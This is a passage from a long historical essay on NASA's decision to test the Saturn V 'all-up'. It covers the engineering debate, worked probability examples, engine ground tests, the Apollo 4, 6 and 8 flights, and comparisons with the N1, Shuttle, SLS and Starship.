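In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun wrote that Mueller's plan had "sounded reckless" but that Mueller's reasoning was impeccable. Mueller's supporters also had practical arguments against testing with dummy stages. These would carry water to match the weight of the real stages, but water is about 14 times as dense as liquid hydrogen, so the tanks would be much smaller and the test rocket much shorter than the real one. Air would flow around it differently, and it would bend differently. Filling full-sized tanks with liquid hydrogen would fix this, but then the engineers might as well burn the hydrogen and test the stage.

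This argument is weaker than von Braun makes it sound. Marshall could have kept the right outer shape by putting water in a full-length shell, but the weight would still have been in the wrong places, so Marshall would have learned less from the flight about how the complete rocket moved.

Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, later stressed that under the step-by-step plan, crews in Florida would have had to rearrange the launch site for each new version of the rocket. He thought the time this took would have made a landing within the decade very doubtful. Debus, who ran the site, supported Mueller as soon as he had thought the idea through. According to Mueller, Debus had seen enough rockets blow up to know that any stage could fail.

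Mueller added that upper stages were more likely to fail than first stages because engineers spent less time on them. If so, flying the first stage alone would test the stage least likely to fail. He also thought that preparing a single stage for flight left much of the work on the complete rocket undone.

These arguments show that step-by-step flights would have taught Marshall less, and taken longer, than its engineers assumed, but they don't answer Haeussermann's question of whether a complete Saturn V was likely to work the first time. Dieter Grau, another senior member of von Braun's team, later described the dispute as a standoff in which Mueller could not guarantee success and his opponents could not guarantee failure. Von Braun decided that Marshall should share the risk.

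Von Braun replied on 8 November that there was "no fundamental reason" why the first Saturn V could not fly all-up, but asked NASA to keep a "fall back" position in case technical, scheduling or funding problems came up before the launch. Presumably this meant staying ready to fly with dummy upper stages if, for example, the S-II was late. Before sending the letter, he read it to Mueller over the telephone and warned him that a week was too short to replan a program with dozens of contractors. He also told Mueller that the Marshall team was "solidly behind" the idea, which Bilstein describes as stretching things a bit.

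Mueller remembered winning von Braun over at a large meeting in Huntsville, where he said he saw no other way to reach the Moon in the decade. Mueller recalled that von Braun replied, "Well, it's risky, but I agree." In von Braun's own account, Mueller raised the idea casually on a visit in 1964, months after the letter in which von Braun accepted it. Gilruth's engineers in Houston also needed persuading, since they were no more used to testing this way than von Braun's. By spring 1964 Nicholas Golovin, whose 1962 study had called for at least 25 launches before a crew flew, reported that Marshall's managers enthusiastically supported all-up testing. Some of their staff still had doubts, and Bilstein says von Braun privately did too.

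### Live stages and the two-success rule

Von Braun later wrote that without all-up testing the landing could not have come as early as 1969. He wrote that before Mueller, NASA had planned on about 20 Saturn Vs. At least ten would have flown without a crew, and the landing might have come on the 17th flight. Mueller's schedule ended in August 1969 with SA-515, the 15th Saturn V, and by then had launches two months apart. At that rate, the 17th would have flown in December 1969, the last month before the deadline.

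Most of the saving in this account comes from the two-success rule. Cutting the uncrewed flights from ten to two removes eight launches, which saves 16 months at one launch every two months. But ten was probably more than NASA had officially planned. Webb's 1962 schedule put a crew on a Saturn V 14 months after its first flight, and ten uncrewed launches would have fitted into that time only at one every six weeks. Bilstein's wording suggests that the earlier plan had the first crew on the seventh flight. In that case, the rule removed four flights and saved nine months on Mueller's schedule.

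Live upper stages would not have saved those nine months if NASA had still waited until the seventh flight to carry a crew. But the two-success rule depended on live upper stages. Under the step-by-step plan, the third Saturn V would have been the first to fly with all three stages live, and NASA could hardly have put astronauts on it.

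## When does testing everything at once save time?

Haeussermann had asked how likely a new first stage was to work, and nobody in 1963 could give a good answer. But we can assume some probabilities of success, calculate how many launches each method would need, and see what would change the result.

### A worked example

Suppose that a rocket's three stages work independently, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the Saturn V. A complete flight succeeds only if all three stages work, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612, or about 61 percent. If each flight succeeds with chance p, one success takes 1/p flights on average, so two complete successes take an average of 2 ÷ 0.612, or about 3.3 flights.

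In step-by-step testing, engineers fly the first stage until it works, which takes 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1 flights on average. They then fly the first two stages together until both work, which takes 1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.4 flights. Finally, they need two complete successes, which take another 3.3 flights. The total is about 5.8 flights. All-up testing skips the first two steps, so it saves 2.5 flights.

This comparison is biased toward all-up testing, though. Both methods end with the same two successes, and step-by-step testing only adds flights before them. The chances of success are held fixed, so the comparison leaves out learning, which is the reason for flying the extra tests.

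A fairer version assumes that once a stage has worked in flight, it always works. Both methods then average the same number of failures, about 0.5. All-up testing also needs two successes, for a total of 2.5 flights. Step-by-step testing needs one success with the first stage, one with the first two stages together and two with the complete rocket, for a total of 4.5 flights. The table adds a much worse rocket, whose stages each have an even chance of working.

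| Chance that each stage works | Do engineers learn from flights? | All-up flights | Step-by-step flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 | no | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 | yes | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 each | no | 16 | 22 |
| 0.5 each | yes | 5 | 7 |

All-up testing needs fewer flights in every row, but it may still take longer because a fault is harder to find when every stage is new. With learning, it saves two flights, or eight months at the four-month intervals in Holmes's plan. The better rocket fails about 0.5 times on average, so each failure would have to take 15 months longer to find and fix before all-up testing stopped saving time. The worse rocket fails three times on average, so less than three extra months per failure would cancel the saving.

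Marshall also worried about losing live upper stages when a first stage failed. With learning, the better rocket uses an average of 2.5 third stages under all-up testing and 2.2 under step-by-step testing, so the extra loss is small. All-up testing also uses two fewer first stages. For the worse rocket, all-up testing uses two more third stages and two more spacecraft, which is a serious cost. Bilstein puts the first Saturn V at $135 million and its spacecraft at $45 million.

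He also estimates that flying the Saturn V in four steps would have taken 12 extra months and hundreds of millions of dollars. The 12-month estimate assumes that the upper stages were ready when the first stage was. If Marshall had flown the first stage (S-IC) while waiting for a late second stage (S-II), those flights would have delayed the landing only if they took people, money or the launch pad away from the complete rocket.

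### Firing the engines on the ground

The example suggests that all-up testing works best when each stage is already likely to succeed. Engineers can improve a stage's chances before the first launch by running the hardware on the ground.

Robert Biggs, who worked on the F-1 engine at Rocketdyne, reports in NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023) that F-1s ran for more than 280,000 seconds over the whole program. An early Saturn V launch ran five of them for about 150 seconds each, so matching that total would have taken about 370 launches. The 65 engines that flew account for at most 4 percent of the total.

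Some of this testing exposed faults that would have destroyed a rocket. The best known was combustion instability, in which uneven burning sets off violent pressure waves inside the engine. It happened 11 times in the second year of testing, damaging the engine each time and destroying it three times. Engineers tried 14 designs of the injector, which sprays propellant into the combustion chamber, and 15 arrangements of the baffles that divide it into compartments. To test the solution, they set off small bombs inside running engines and required the disturbance to die out within 45 milliseconds.

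Four more engines were lost when vanes broke in the liquid-oxygen pump, each time about 110 seconds into a run. Two investigations found no reason for the timing, and the engineers decided it was a coincidence. They changed the design and limited each pump wheel to 3,500 seconds of running. No flight engine ran for more than 800 seconds. According to Biggs, people who knew the F-1 still held their breath on every launch until 110 seconds had passed.

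The two faults destroyed seven engines on test stands. In flight, each of those failures could have cost a whole rocket.

Rocketdyne also ran every production engine before delivery, once for 40 seconds and once for 165 seconds, the full burn time of a later mission. Engineers then installed five engines in the stage that would fly and fired them together for 125 seconds. Each engine had therefore run for at least 330 seconds before launch, about twice as long as it would run in flight. Bilstein gives an average of 650 seconds, perhaps because many engines needed extra runs.

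Firing the whole stage could catch mistakes that engine tests could not. During the ground firing of the 11th S-IC, fuel leaked and caught fire, and Rocketdyne had to scrap two engines. A mechanic had attached a hydraulic line over a cover that someone had left on a port. The engines had passed their own tests because the line was not fitted until Boeing installed the engines in the stage.

Rocketdyne also ran the equivalent of 336 F-1 tests without a failure, announcing in advance which ones would count. By the same calculation that requires 59 straight successes to show 95 percent reliability, 336 successes show with 95 percent confidence that an engine works at least 99.1 percent of the time. All five engines on a first stage would then work at least 95.6 percent of the time. Some of these tests may have come after the first launch, and they can't rule out faults that appear only in flight,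 but they are still much stronger evidence about the engines than two successful launches would be.

The J-2, which burned liquid hydrogen, was harder to develop. Paul Coffman, who managed its development at Rocketdyne, recalls in *Remembering the Giants* that the company had 38 engines for development alone. It had run about 1,700 tests by the time the engine qualified for flight and more than 3,000 by the end of the program. The formal demonstration required 30 tests and 3,750 seconds of running, over seven times the engine's full run of 500 seconds. "This was a schedule-driven program; cost was no object," Coffman says. The cost of this ground work has to be set against the money Apollo saved by flying fewer test rockets.

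Marshall tested the rest of the rocket in a similar way. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* describes a simulator with replicas of the propellant tanks, which engineers could fill, pressurise and vent. Another simulated how the guidance system would respond to high winds or the loss of an S-II engine. In May 1966, NASA rolled a full-size, non-flying Saturn V out to the launch pad so that crews could test the site and practise their procedures.

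Von Braun's team calculated the reliability of the whole rocket by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, and required the result to stay above 99 percent. For example, about 50,000 parts, each with a demonstrated reliability of 0.9999998, would give 99 percent. If the Saturn V really was that reliable, two successes would take only slightly more than two flights. But this calculation leaves out design errors that affect many parts at once and mistakes like the mechanic's.

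### What only a flight could show

Engineers wrapped the F-1 engines in insulation to protect them from the heat of their own exhaust, and tested it by aiming a jet engine's exhaust at a wrapped F-1. The insulation passed after some changes. Then a thunderstorm in Florida soaked it while a Saturn V stood on the launch pad. The earlier tests had not covered wet insulation, so the engineers had to test wet panels in a hurry and add vents to let the steam out.

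The J-2 had a more serious problem. Starting it required a burst of cold hydrogen at the right temperature and pressure, and a poorly timed start could burn out part of the engine. Rocketdyne's high-altitude simulation chamber reproduced a start poorly. Coffman says that engineers learned from the first Saturn IB flights how little they understood the problem, and he takes this as an argument for flying early. The engineers then spent 18 months testing the engine in an Air Force vacuum chamber in Tennessee large enough to hold an entire S-IVB.

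Those Saturn IB flights gave the Saturn V some of the benefits of step-by-step testing. By November 1967 NASA had launched ten Saturn Is and three Saturn IBs without losing one. The Saturn I had shown that eight engines could work together in a first stage and that an upper stage could burn liquid hydrogen. The Saturn IB had flown the S-IVB and the instrument unit three times and tested the Apollo heat shield.

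The first Saturn V flight was an all-up test, but it also built on NASA's earlier work with smaller rockets. Without that work, flying everything at once would have been much riskier.

### RAND's back-up plan

In May 1965, 18 months after Mueller's order, E. Harris and J. Brom of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, wrote a secret report on how astronauts could reach the Moon by 1970 without launching on the Saturn V, in case the rocket was not safe enough for them in time. *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* describes their plan.

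The Saturn V would put the lunar module and an empty command and service module into Earth orbit. The crew would follow on a Saturn IB in a second command and service module, the ferry, dock with the first and move across. They would leave the ferry behind, restart the Saturn V's S-IVB stage and continue to the Moon as in the normal plan. The only new equipment was a docking unit for the ferry, which Harris and Brom thought would take about a year and "perhaps several million dollars" to develop.

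They did not say which rocket should go first. The S-IVB would lose 700 pounds of liquid hydrogen an hour to boiling, so a crew that launched second would have to reach the stage and restart it within four and a half hours. The empty spacecraft would not need its 2,900-pound escape rocket, and carrying more hydrogen instead could extend the limit to nearly ten hours. If the crew went first, they could wait in orbit for four to seven days and still complete the mission within two weeks. NASA expected a Gemini flight later that year to show that astronauts could stay in space that long.

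Harris and Brom were planning for a Saturn V that could fly but that NASA could not certify as safe enough for a crew. Their study doesn't prove that they expected this to happen. A rocket that fails one time in five can still deliver cargo if there are enough spares, but few people would put astronauts on it. The back-up plan would have let NASA use such a rocket, but every mission would have needed a second launch. The plan also relied on the Saturn V to carry the spacecraft and on the S-IVB to restart. NASA did not adopt it.

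### How other rockets fared

Before Apollo, all-up testing had worked on the Minuteman missile. The missile first flew only two and a half years after the Air Force set the requirement for it (*Appendix 3.2 Cape Canaveral Chronology*, 2016). Phillips watched the flight from the blockhouse (*America's Strategic Ace in the Hole*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The Air Force had already done some of the intermediate steps on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *September 15, 1959* describes a launch from an underground silo with the missile on a tether, dummy upper stages and only a few seconds of fuel in the first stage. According to Time, tethered tests went so well that the Air Force decided to skip the usual flight tests of components. It had approved production of an initial force of 150 missiles in March 1960, 11 months before the first flight, and losing a test missile would have cost little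 compared with an order of that size.

The N1, the Soviet rocket for landing a cosmonaut on the Moon, shows how testing everything at once can go wrong. It also flew with live upper stages from the start. Its first stage had 30 engines, but the program had no stand big enough to fire the whole stage. Some of the valves in each engine worked only once, so engineers could not fire an engine and then fly it. They fired samples from each batch and flew the rest.

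The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and failed each time while the first stage was still running. On the second attempt, the rocket fell back and destroyed the launch pad, and almost two years passed before the third. The last flight failed seconds before the first stage was due to finish its burn. No N1 second stage ever fired in flight, so the program lost four sets of upper stages without learning how they performed.

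Minuteman engineers also had to rely on testing samples, since a solid-fuel motor burns only once. But each Minuteman stage had a single motor, so firing a motor tested almost the whole stage. Firing one N1 engine did not show how 30 would behave when they shared plumbing, vibration and a control system. Even if each engine had a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 would work only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the Saturn V's five. The designers meant the N1 to keep flying after losing a few engines, but they could not test this on the ground with the real stage.

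The missing test stand was only part of the reason the N1 failed. The program also started late and had less money than Apollo, and its designers feuded. Step-by-step flights would have met the same first-stage failures, but those failures would not have destroyed upper stages as well.

NASA took more risk with people on the Space Shuttle than it had on Apollo. The first Shuttle to reach orbit, launched on 12 April 1981, carried two astronauts, with no uncrewed flight before it. NASA had landed a test orbiter in glide tests in 1977, fired the solid boosters on the ground and run the main engines for more than 100,000 seconds, including firings of all three together. Problems with the engines and the heat shield, rather than the flight plan, limited the schedule, delaying the launch by about two years.

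The first shuttle mission succeeded, although the pressure wave when the boosters ignited was much stronger than predicted and the orbiter lost 16 heat-shield tiles. Five years later, after 24 successful missions, hot gas leaked through a booster joint and destroyed *Challenger*, killing its crew of seven. Even 24 successes in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that a vehicle works more than 88 percent of the time. A successful all-up flight proves that a design can work but gives little evidence of how often it will.

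The Space Launch System, NASA's current Moon rocket, followed Apollo's method more closely. NASA fired its core stage on the ground in January 2021, but the test stopped after 67 seconds. A second firing in March ran for just over eight minutes. The complete rocket flew in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon. NASA assigned astronauts to the second flight.

Most of the Space Launch System was familiar hardware. Its main engines had already flown on Shuttles, and its boosters were longer versions of the Shuttle's. Yet it first flew in 2022, although Congress had asked for it to be operational by the end of 2016. All-up testing could not recover the six years already lost on the ground. That single complete flight revealed that the Orion capsule's heat shield lost charred material in unexpected places during its return, but NASA took two years to announce the cause.

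NASA has since added a step to the Moon missions themselves. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency changed Artemis III from a landing to a mid-2027 mission to practise rendezvous and docking with commercial lunar landers. This isn't dead-end testing in Mueller's terms, because the mission uses vehicles intended for later landings.

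### Starship

SpaceX used all-up testing differently for Starship, a two-stage rocket larger than the Saturn V. It first flew prototypes of the upper stage alone to altitudes of about ten kilometres, and several exploded. In February 2023 it fired 31 of the first stage's 33 engines together on the pad for a few seconds. In April it launched the complete rocket, which lost several engines, tumbled and blew up about four minutes into the flight. The exhaust also tore up the concrete under the launch pad, which the brief firing had not revealed as a problem.

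Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship into orbit for 1st time*). That was 41 months after the first launch of the complete vehicle. The Saturn V reached orbit on its first flight, but the comparison is harsh on Starship. SpaceX had kept earlier flights just short of orbit, and the company's account, reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), describes Flight 14 as the first attempt to reach it. SpaceX was also trying to recover and reuse both stages, which nobody attempted with the Saturn V.

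Even so, many of the earlier flights failed. Dunn's *SpaceX launches Starship on another test flight* (2026) reports that upper stages before Flight 13 had exploded at splashdown or broken up in midair. Cameron and Kovac's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026) refers to "years of botched tests". SpaceX also kept changing the rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) describes the 12th flight, in May 2026, which was the first of a redesigned version and on which several booster engines failed. Success with one version was only partial evidence that the next would work, which weakens the assumption that a stage keeps working once it has worked.

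SpaceX could accept these failures because it had another rocket to fly soon after each one. The first 14 launches came about three months apart on average, compared with 15 months for the N1's four launches. The rocket can also survive some engine failures. On Flight 14, one engine shut down early on each stage, and the upper stage compensated by burning its other five for longer. Before Flight 13, several booster engines failed to ignite and the launch stopped at the last second, so SpaceX replaced six of them and flew a week later.

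On the next flight, on 13 and 14 November 2026, SpaceX planned to catch both stages for the first time on a single flight, using the launch tower's mechanical arms. It called off the booster's catch for safety reasons and sent the booster into the sea, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. The upper stage stayed up for most of a day, and Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the tower then caught it. The upper stage could still do its own test because the booster had already done its part of the launch.

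### Rare failures or cheap failures

Each of these programs had other advantages or troubles, so comparing them can't show how much time a test method saves. But the comparison suggests that all-up testing works only when failures are rare or easy to recover from. The Saturn V's builders made failures rare by firing every stage on the ground and flying some of the rocket's parts on smaller rockets. SpaceX made failures easier to recover from by building rockets quickly and flying without crews. The N1's builders could do neither, and the rocket's second failed launch also destroyed a launch pad.

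When several new stages fly together, engineers also need measurements detailed enough to show which part failed first, and test stands where they can reproduce the failure. Marshall and Rocketdyne had both by 1968, when J-2 engines failed on the second Saturn V. Finally, testing everything at once saves time only if test flights are what is delaying the program. On the Shuttle and the Space Launch System, late hardware caused years of delay that no choice of flight plan could have prevented.

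In October 1963, Apollo did not yet meet these conditions, and most of the work needed to justify Mueller's order still lay ahead. The J-2 had not completed a full-length run, and the F-1 did not qualify for flight until the end of 1964. Nobody had fired a complete S-IC, and its first run with all five engines, on 16 April 1965, lasted 6.5 seconds. Mueller was betting that ground testing would make the rocket ready, but he was not yet committing NASA to launch it. Under von Braun's fall-back position, NASA could still return to dummy stages if the tests went badly, which made the order less reckless than it sounded in Huntsville.

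## What happened when the complete rockets flew?

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 with every stage live, and almost nothing went wrong. The second flew five months later, lost two engines on the way up and could not restart a third. NASA put three astronauts on the next Saturn V and sent them into orbit around the Moon. Mueller had asked in 1963 for two successful flights before a crew flew, but he later judged that only one of the two had been a success.

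### Ten months late

NASA numbered the first Saturn V AS-501 and called its flight Apollo 4. To launch in January 1967, as Mueller had planned, NASA needed all the rocket's stages in Florida by June 1966. The second stage, the S-II, arrived seven months late, on 21 January 1967, after technicians found cracks in it at the test site in Mississippi, according to *Moonport*. Meanwhile, the launch crew had stacked the other stages around a spool-shaped spacer so they could start checking them.

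Six days after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA took the spacecraft off AS-501 to examine its wiring. Inspectors recorded 1,407 discrepancies, and repairs went on into June. A March briefing agenda cited by Bilstein listed 1,200 problems with the vehicle, which work teams planned to clear at 80 a day. One problem was a stray bolt in an F-1 engine. Engineers had to find out how the bolt got there in case it happened again.

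Then North American found about 80 flaws in the welds of another S-II at its California factory. Because the S-II in Florida might have the same flaws, NASA took the rocket apart to inspect that stage. *Moonport* dates this decision to 24 May and Bilstein puts it in June, but the stage was back in place by the middle of June. Boeing also rechecked its first stage and found it sound. The complete rocket left the assembly building on 26 August.

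The launch crew still had to rehearse the countdown, which meant loading the propellants and stopping just short of ignition. They planned six days for this, but it took 17, from 27 September to 13 October. According to *Moonport*, a computer failed on 4 October, 45 minutes from the end, and the crew had to drain 1.9 million litres of kerosene and liquid oxygen and return the count to 13 hours before launch. They resumed on 9 October, but more faults followed, and they became so tired that the launch director, Rocco Petrone, gave them two days off. They also damaged parts of the S-II by filling its oxygen tank too fast, and damp shorted cables on the third stage. Later Saturn V rehearsals took four days, according to The Space Review.

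Mueller's schedule had allowed seven months between the arrival of the last stage and the launch, but AS-501 took almost ten. The extra work in Florida therefore accounts for about three months of the ten-month launch delay, and the late S-II accounts for the other seven.

Under all-up testing, the rocket could not fly until its slowest stage was ready. The S-IC first stage was in Florida by September 1966. Under von Braun's fall-back plan, NASA might have launched it with dummy upper stages in the spring or summer of 1967, although the launch site's liquid-oxygen system needed changes that spring. A second flight, with a live S-II, could have followed about four months later. Step-by-step testing might therefore have proved two stages by November 1967, by which time all-up testing had proved all three and the spacecraft's heat shield.

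### Apollo 4

A failure in the first two minutes would have destroyed $180 million worth of rocket and spacecraft and revealed nothing about the upper stages.

AS-501 lifted off at 7:00:01 a.m. The first stage burned for 151 seconds, and the second stage shut down 3.5 seconds later than planned. The S-IVB third stage reached orbit, circled the Earth twice and restarted, although its hydrogen-tank pressure was slightly low. The command module then re-entered the atmosphere at about 25,000 miles per hour (40,000 km/h), the speed of a return from the Moon. In the firing room, von Braun told Rudolph that he had never thought such a flawless flight possible on the first try.

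### Apollo 6

The launch crew prepared the second Saturn V alongside the first, AS-501, but often had to stop work on the second because AS-501 needed the people and equipment. The second rocket took off on 4 April 1968, a year after Mueller's date.

About 110 seconds into the flight of Apollo 6, the rocket began to stretch and shorten along its length about five times a second. Engineers call this "pogo", after the pogo stick. The thrust of any rocket engine varies slightly. The variations shake the structure, which shakes the propellant in the feed pipes, which changes the thrust again. Normally the vibration dies out. But a rocket's natural frequency changes as its tanks empty, and if that frequency comes close to the engines' frequency, the vibration grows with each cycle. On Apollo 6 the engines pulsed about 5.5 times a second, and the structure's natural frequency rose to 5.25.

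The shaking lasted about 30 seconds. In the command module it reached 0.6 g, more than twice the 0.25 g that NASA had allowed for crews on Gemini, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. During the shaking, about three square metres of outer skin tore off the adapter that would house the lunar module.

The second stage ran well at first, but engine 2 weakened and shut down 412 seconds after liftoff. Engine 3 stopped a second or two later. The guidance system kept the rocket steady and burned the other three engines for 58 seconds longer than normal. The third stage also burned longer and reached a lopsided orbit, but it failed to restart two orbits later. Controllers used the spacecraft's own engine to raise it to 22,200 kilometres, which left too little propellant to speed up the return. The command module hit the atmosphere about 11 percent slower than planned.

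Mueller told reporters at the launch site that Apollo 6 was "a good job all around". He later admitted that it "will have to be defined as a failure", according to *Moonport*.

### How engineers found the faults

Investigators could not examine the failed engines, so they worked from radioed measurements. Temperature sensors near engine 2 had picked up cold gas about 70 seconds after the second stage ignited, which meant that hydrogen was leaking. Just before the engine stopped, the sensors recorded a burst of hot gas. The investigators concluded that the thin fuel line feeding the engine's igniter had cracked and then broken, letting hot gas escape from the combustion chamber.

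As the pressure dropped, an automatic system sent signals to close engine 2's fuel and oxygen valves. But someone had crossed the wires, and the signal for the oxygen valve went to engine 3 instead, so one broken line shut down both engines. The corresponding line in the third stage's engine also broke.

Explaining why the lines broke was harder. Rocketdyne tested them at higher pressures, flow rates and vibration levels than they would meet in flight, and they survived. Then the company put eight lines in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them at normal rates, and all eight broke within 100 seconds.

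Each line had two flexible sections, or bellows, inside a metal braid. Bilstein explains that in ordinary tests the cold line turned the surrounding air to liquid, which collected under the braid and damped the vibration. American Spacecraft's *The Shakedown Cruises*, Phillips's own account of 1968, attributes the damping to ice. In either case, the damping depended on the surrounding air and would not occur in space, so more firings of the same kind would not have revealed the fault. Rocketdyne replaced the bellows with bends in the pipe.

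Oddly, ten J-2 engines had already flown on the Saturn IBs and Apollo 4 without a reported break of this kind. Perhaps small differences in flow determined whether a line vibrated hard enough to fail.

To fix the pogo, engineers let helium into a cavity in each liquid-oxygen pipe of the first stage. The gas acted as a shock absorber and moved the engines' frequency away from that of the structure. NASA's *55 Years Ago* adds that two of the five F-1 engines had accidentally been at the same frequency, which made the shaking worse. The torn adapter was a separate problem. Air and moisture trapped in its honeycomb panels had expanded in the heat, so technicians drilled vent holes and added a layer of cork.

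In August 1968 engineers in Mississippi fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new fuel lines. Neither firing could fully reproduce flight, because a stage bolted to a stand is surrounded by air and vibrates differently from a complete rocket. Engineers therefore also used mathematical models of the pogo, which they checked against flight data, and tested the new fuel lines separately at the Air Force center in Tennessee.

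### A crew on the third rocket

Days before Apollo 4, Mueller issued a plan to fly the third Saturn V, AS-503, without a crew. According to NASA's *Apollo/Saturn Schedule*, the first landing might come on the ninth Saturn V or later. After Apollo 4 succeeded, Phillips told the center directors that AS-503 would carry astronauts if Apollo 6 also went well.

Apollo 6 did not go well, but on 24 April, 20 days after the flight, Phillips recommended that the next Saturn V, AS-503, carry a crew. Webb approved the preparations within three days but did not yet authorise the flight, which depended on repairs to the Saturn V and on Apollo 7, the first crewed test of the spacecraft. If the repairs failed, AS-503 would carry a dummy spacecraft instead.

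The flight record gave little support for this. With one success in two flights, NASA could be 95 percent confident only that the chance of success was above about 2.5 percent. It relied instead on its explanation of each fault and on ground tests of each repair. That was reasonable if the engineers had found every serious fault, but two flights were too few to show that they had.

### Why Apollo 8 went to the Moon

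NASA planned to use AS-503 to test the lunar module in Earth orbit in December 1968. The lunar module arrived in Florida in June with leaks, and electrical interference then affected its radar. Mueller said in July that engineers were changing the lunar module three times as often as the command module, and the command module four times as often as the Saturn V. By August, Phillips expected the test to slip to March 1969.

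George Low, who now managed the spacecraft in Houston, proposed flying without the lander. While Grumman finished it, a crew could take the command and service modules into lunar orbit in December and practise navigation and communication at that distance. Low had been considering this since early summer. On 9 August he won over Gilruth in the morning and met von Braun, Debus and Phillips in Huntsville that afternoon. They kept the idea secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise", according to *Chariots for Apollo*.

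Thomas Paine, who had replaced Seamans as Webb's deputy, heard the proposal on 14 August. He reminded the managers that they had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on this rocket. Von Braun answered that once they had decided to fly a crew, the distance did not matter. This was largely true of the Saturn V, but not of the spacecraft, because a crew in low Earth orbit can return within hours, while a crew in lunar orbit depends on one engine to start a journey home of more than two days.

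Webb was shocked by the plan. He allowed NASA to prepare for it, but publicly the agency could commit only to an Earth-orbit flight until Apollo 7 had flown. The plan then passed several reviews:

- On 19 September, Mueller's certification board cleared the Saturn V to carry a crew. Boeing had not finished its pogo analysis, so Phillips asked for a final review in November.
- From 11 to 22 October, Apollo 7 tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit for almost 11 days, longer than a trip to the Moon and back.
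- On 7 November, the board certified the spacecraft, rocket, launch site and control network. A separate crew safety board had also approved them.
- On 10 November, executives from the main contractors gave their views. Nearly all supported lunar orbit, though Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred a single loop around the Moon, *Chariots for Apollo* reports.
- On 11 November, Paine, by then acting head of NASA, approved the flight after telephoning its commander, Frank Borman.

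Most of these reviewers worked on Apollo and wanted it to succeed, although Mueller also consulted the President's science advisers. In *Apollo 8 Mission Selection*, Phillips (1968) plainly warned that only one crewed flight had tested the spacecraft, and that a failure would delay the landing and let critics call the mission rash.

Borman later gave a different reason for the change. In Air & Space's *To Boldly Go*, he recalls hearing that the CIA expected the Soviet Union to send someone around the Moon by the end of the year. The CIA did brief Webb about such plans. But in his notes, which Ertel and Newkirk (1978) summarise in a later volume of *The Apollo Spacecraft*, Low attributes the proposal to the lander's delay and the 1969 deadline. Soviet plans may have made the proposal easier to approve.

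Before Apollo 8 launched on 21 December, Dieter Grau persuaded von Braun to allow one more complete check of the rocket, and Grau's staff found many small mistakes. The first stage flew without pogo, every J-2 engine worked, and the crew circled the Moon ten times before returning on 27 December.

### Planned and actual dates

The table compares Mueller's official schedule of October 1963 with the actual flights.

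| Vehicle | Planned launch | Planned role | Actual launch | Months late | Actual flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | January 1967 | re-entry test | 9 November 1967 | 10 | Apollo 4, no crew |
| 502 | April 1967 | re-entry test | 4 April 1968 | 12 | Apollo 6, no crew |
| 503 | July 1967 | test without a crew | 21 December 1968 | 17 | Apollo 8, crew in lunar orbit |
| 504 | October 1967 | test without a crew | 3 March 1969 | 17 | Apollo 9, lunar module test in Earth orbit |
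| 505 | December 1967 | test without a crew | 18 May 1969 | 17 | Apollo 10, lunar module test near the Moon |
| 506 | February 1968 | test without a crew | 16 July 1969 | 17 | Apollo 11, landing |

All of the delay had built up by the third launch. From then on, NASA launched Saturn Vs at the pace Mueller had planned in 1963. It landed astronauts on the Moon with a rocket that his official schedule had assigned to an uncrewed test.

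Skipping flights mattered as much as keeping that pace. Under the November 1967 plan, four more development flights would have followed the lunar module's first crewed flight. If that crewed flight had still come in March 1969 and later launches had been two months apart, the landing attempt would have come in January 1970, just after Kennedy's deadline. Apollo 8 did the work of at least one of those four flights, and its success made it easier to drop others.

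### Was Apollo 6 a near failure?

No Saturn V lost its mission completely, but Apollo 6 had by far the most problems, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 6 the Saturn V that almost failed* (2018), which disputes the rocket's common reputation for a perfect record. Had Apollo 6 carried a crew, they could not have gone to the Moon. Von Braun maintained that they would have come home safely, but *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* suggests that the shaking might have injured them.

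The uncrewed flights, however, were meant to find such faults. Pogo depends on how the complete rocket vibrates, so a vehicle with dummy upper stages might not have shown it in the same form. All-up testing flew 12 J-2 engines on the first two Saturn Vs, compared with the five that step-by-step testing would have flown, so a rare engine fault was more likely to appear.

The repairs probably did not delay the landing either. The Saturn V was nearly ready for a crew by September 1968, before Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft and about six months before the lunar module could fly. If the spacecraft had been on time, the repairs might have delayed the whole program.

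NASA was lucky that the fuel lines broke before it put a crew on a Saturn V. Two of the first 16 J-2 engines to fly failed this way. If that rate was typical, a Saturn V, which had six J-2s, had about a 45 percent chance of flying without a broken line. Apollo 4 had flown without one, and Apollo 6 could easily have done the same. NASA would then have counted two successes and put a crew on the third rocket with the fault still in its engines.

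## How did the program office and configuration management work?

The program office gave a few managers authority over all of Apollo, and they used configuration management to track exactly what the contractors were building. Mueller and Phillips had spent four years building this system to catch mismatches before launch when, on Apollo 6, a broken fuel line stopped one engine and two crossed wires stopped another.

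### Three centers under Mueller

Until November 1963, the director of a NASA center could have several bosses. A reorganization in November 1961 had put every center under Seamans, but the program offices at headquarters still controlled budgets and technical guidelines. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, explains that a center might work for all five program offices at once, while Seamans had little time to visit the centers or talk to their project managers. In September 1962 an official wrote to Seamans about "gross inadequacies in major management systems". NASA did not issue final instructions on the program directors' responsibilities until June 1963, almost two years after it first drafted them.

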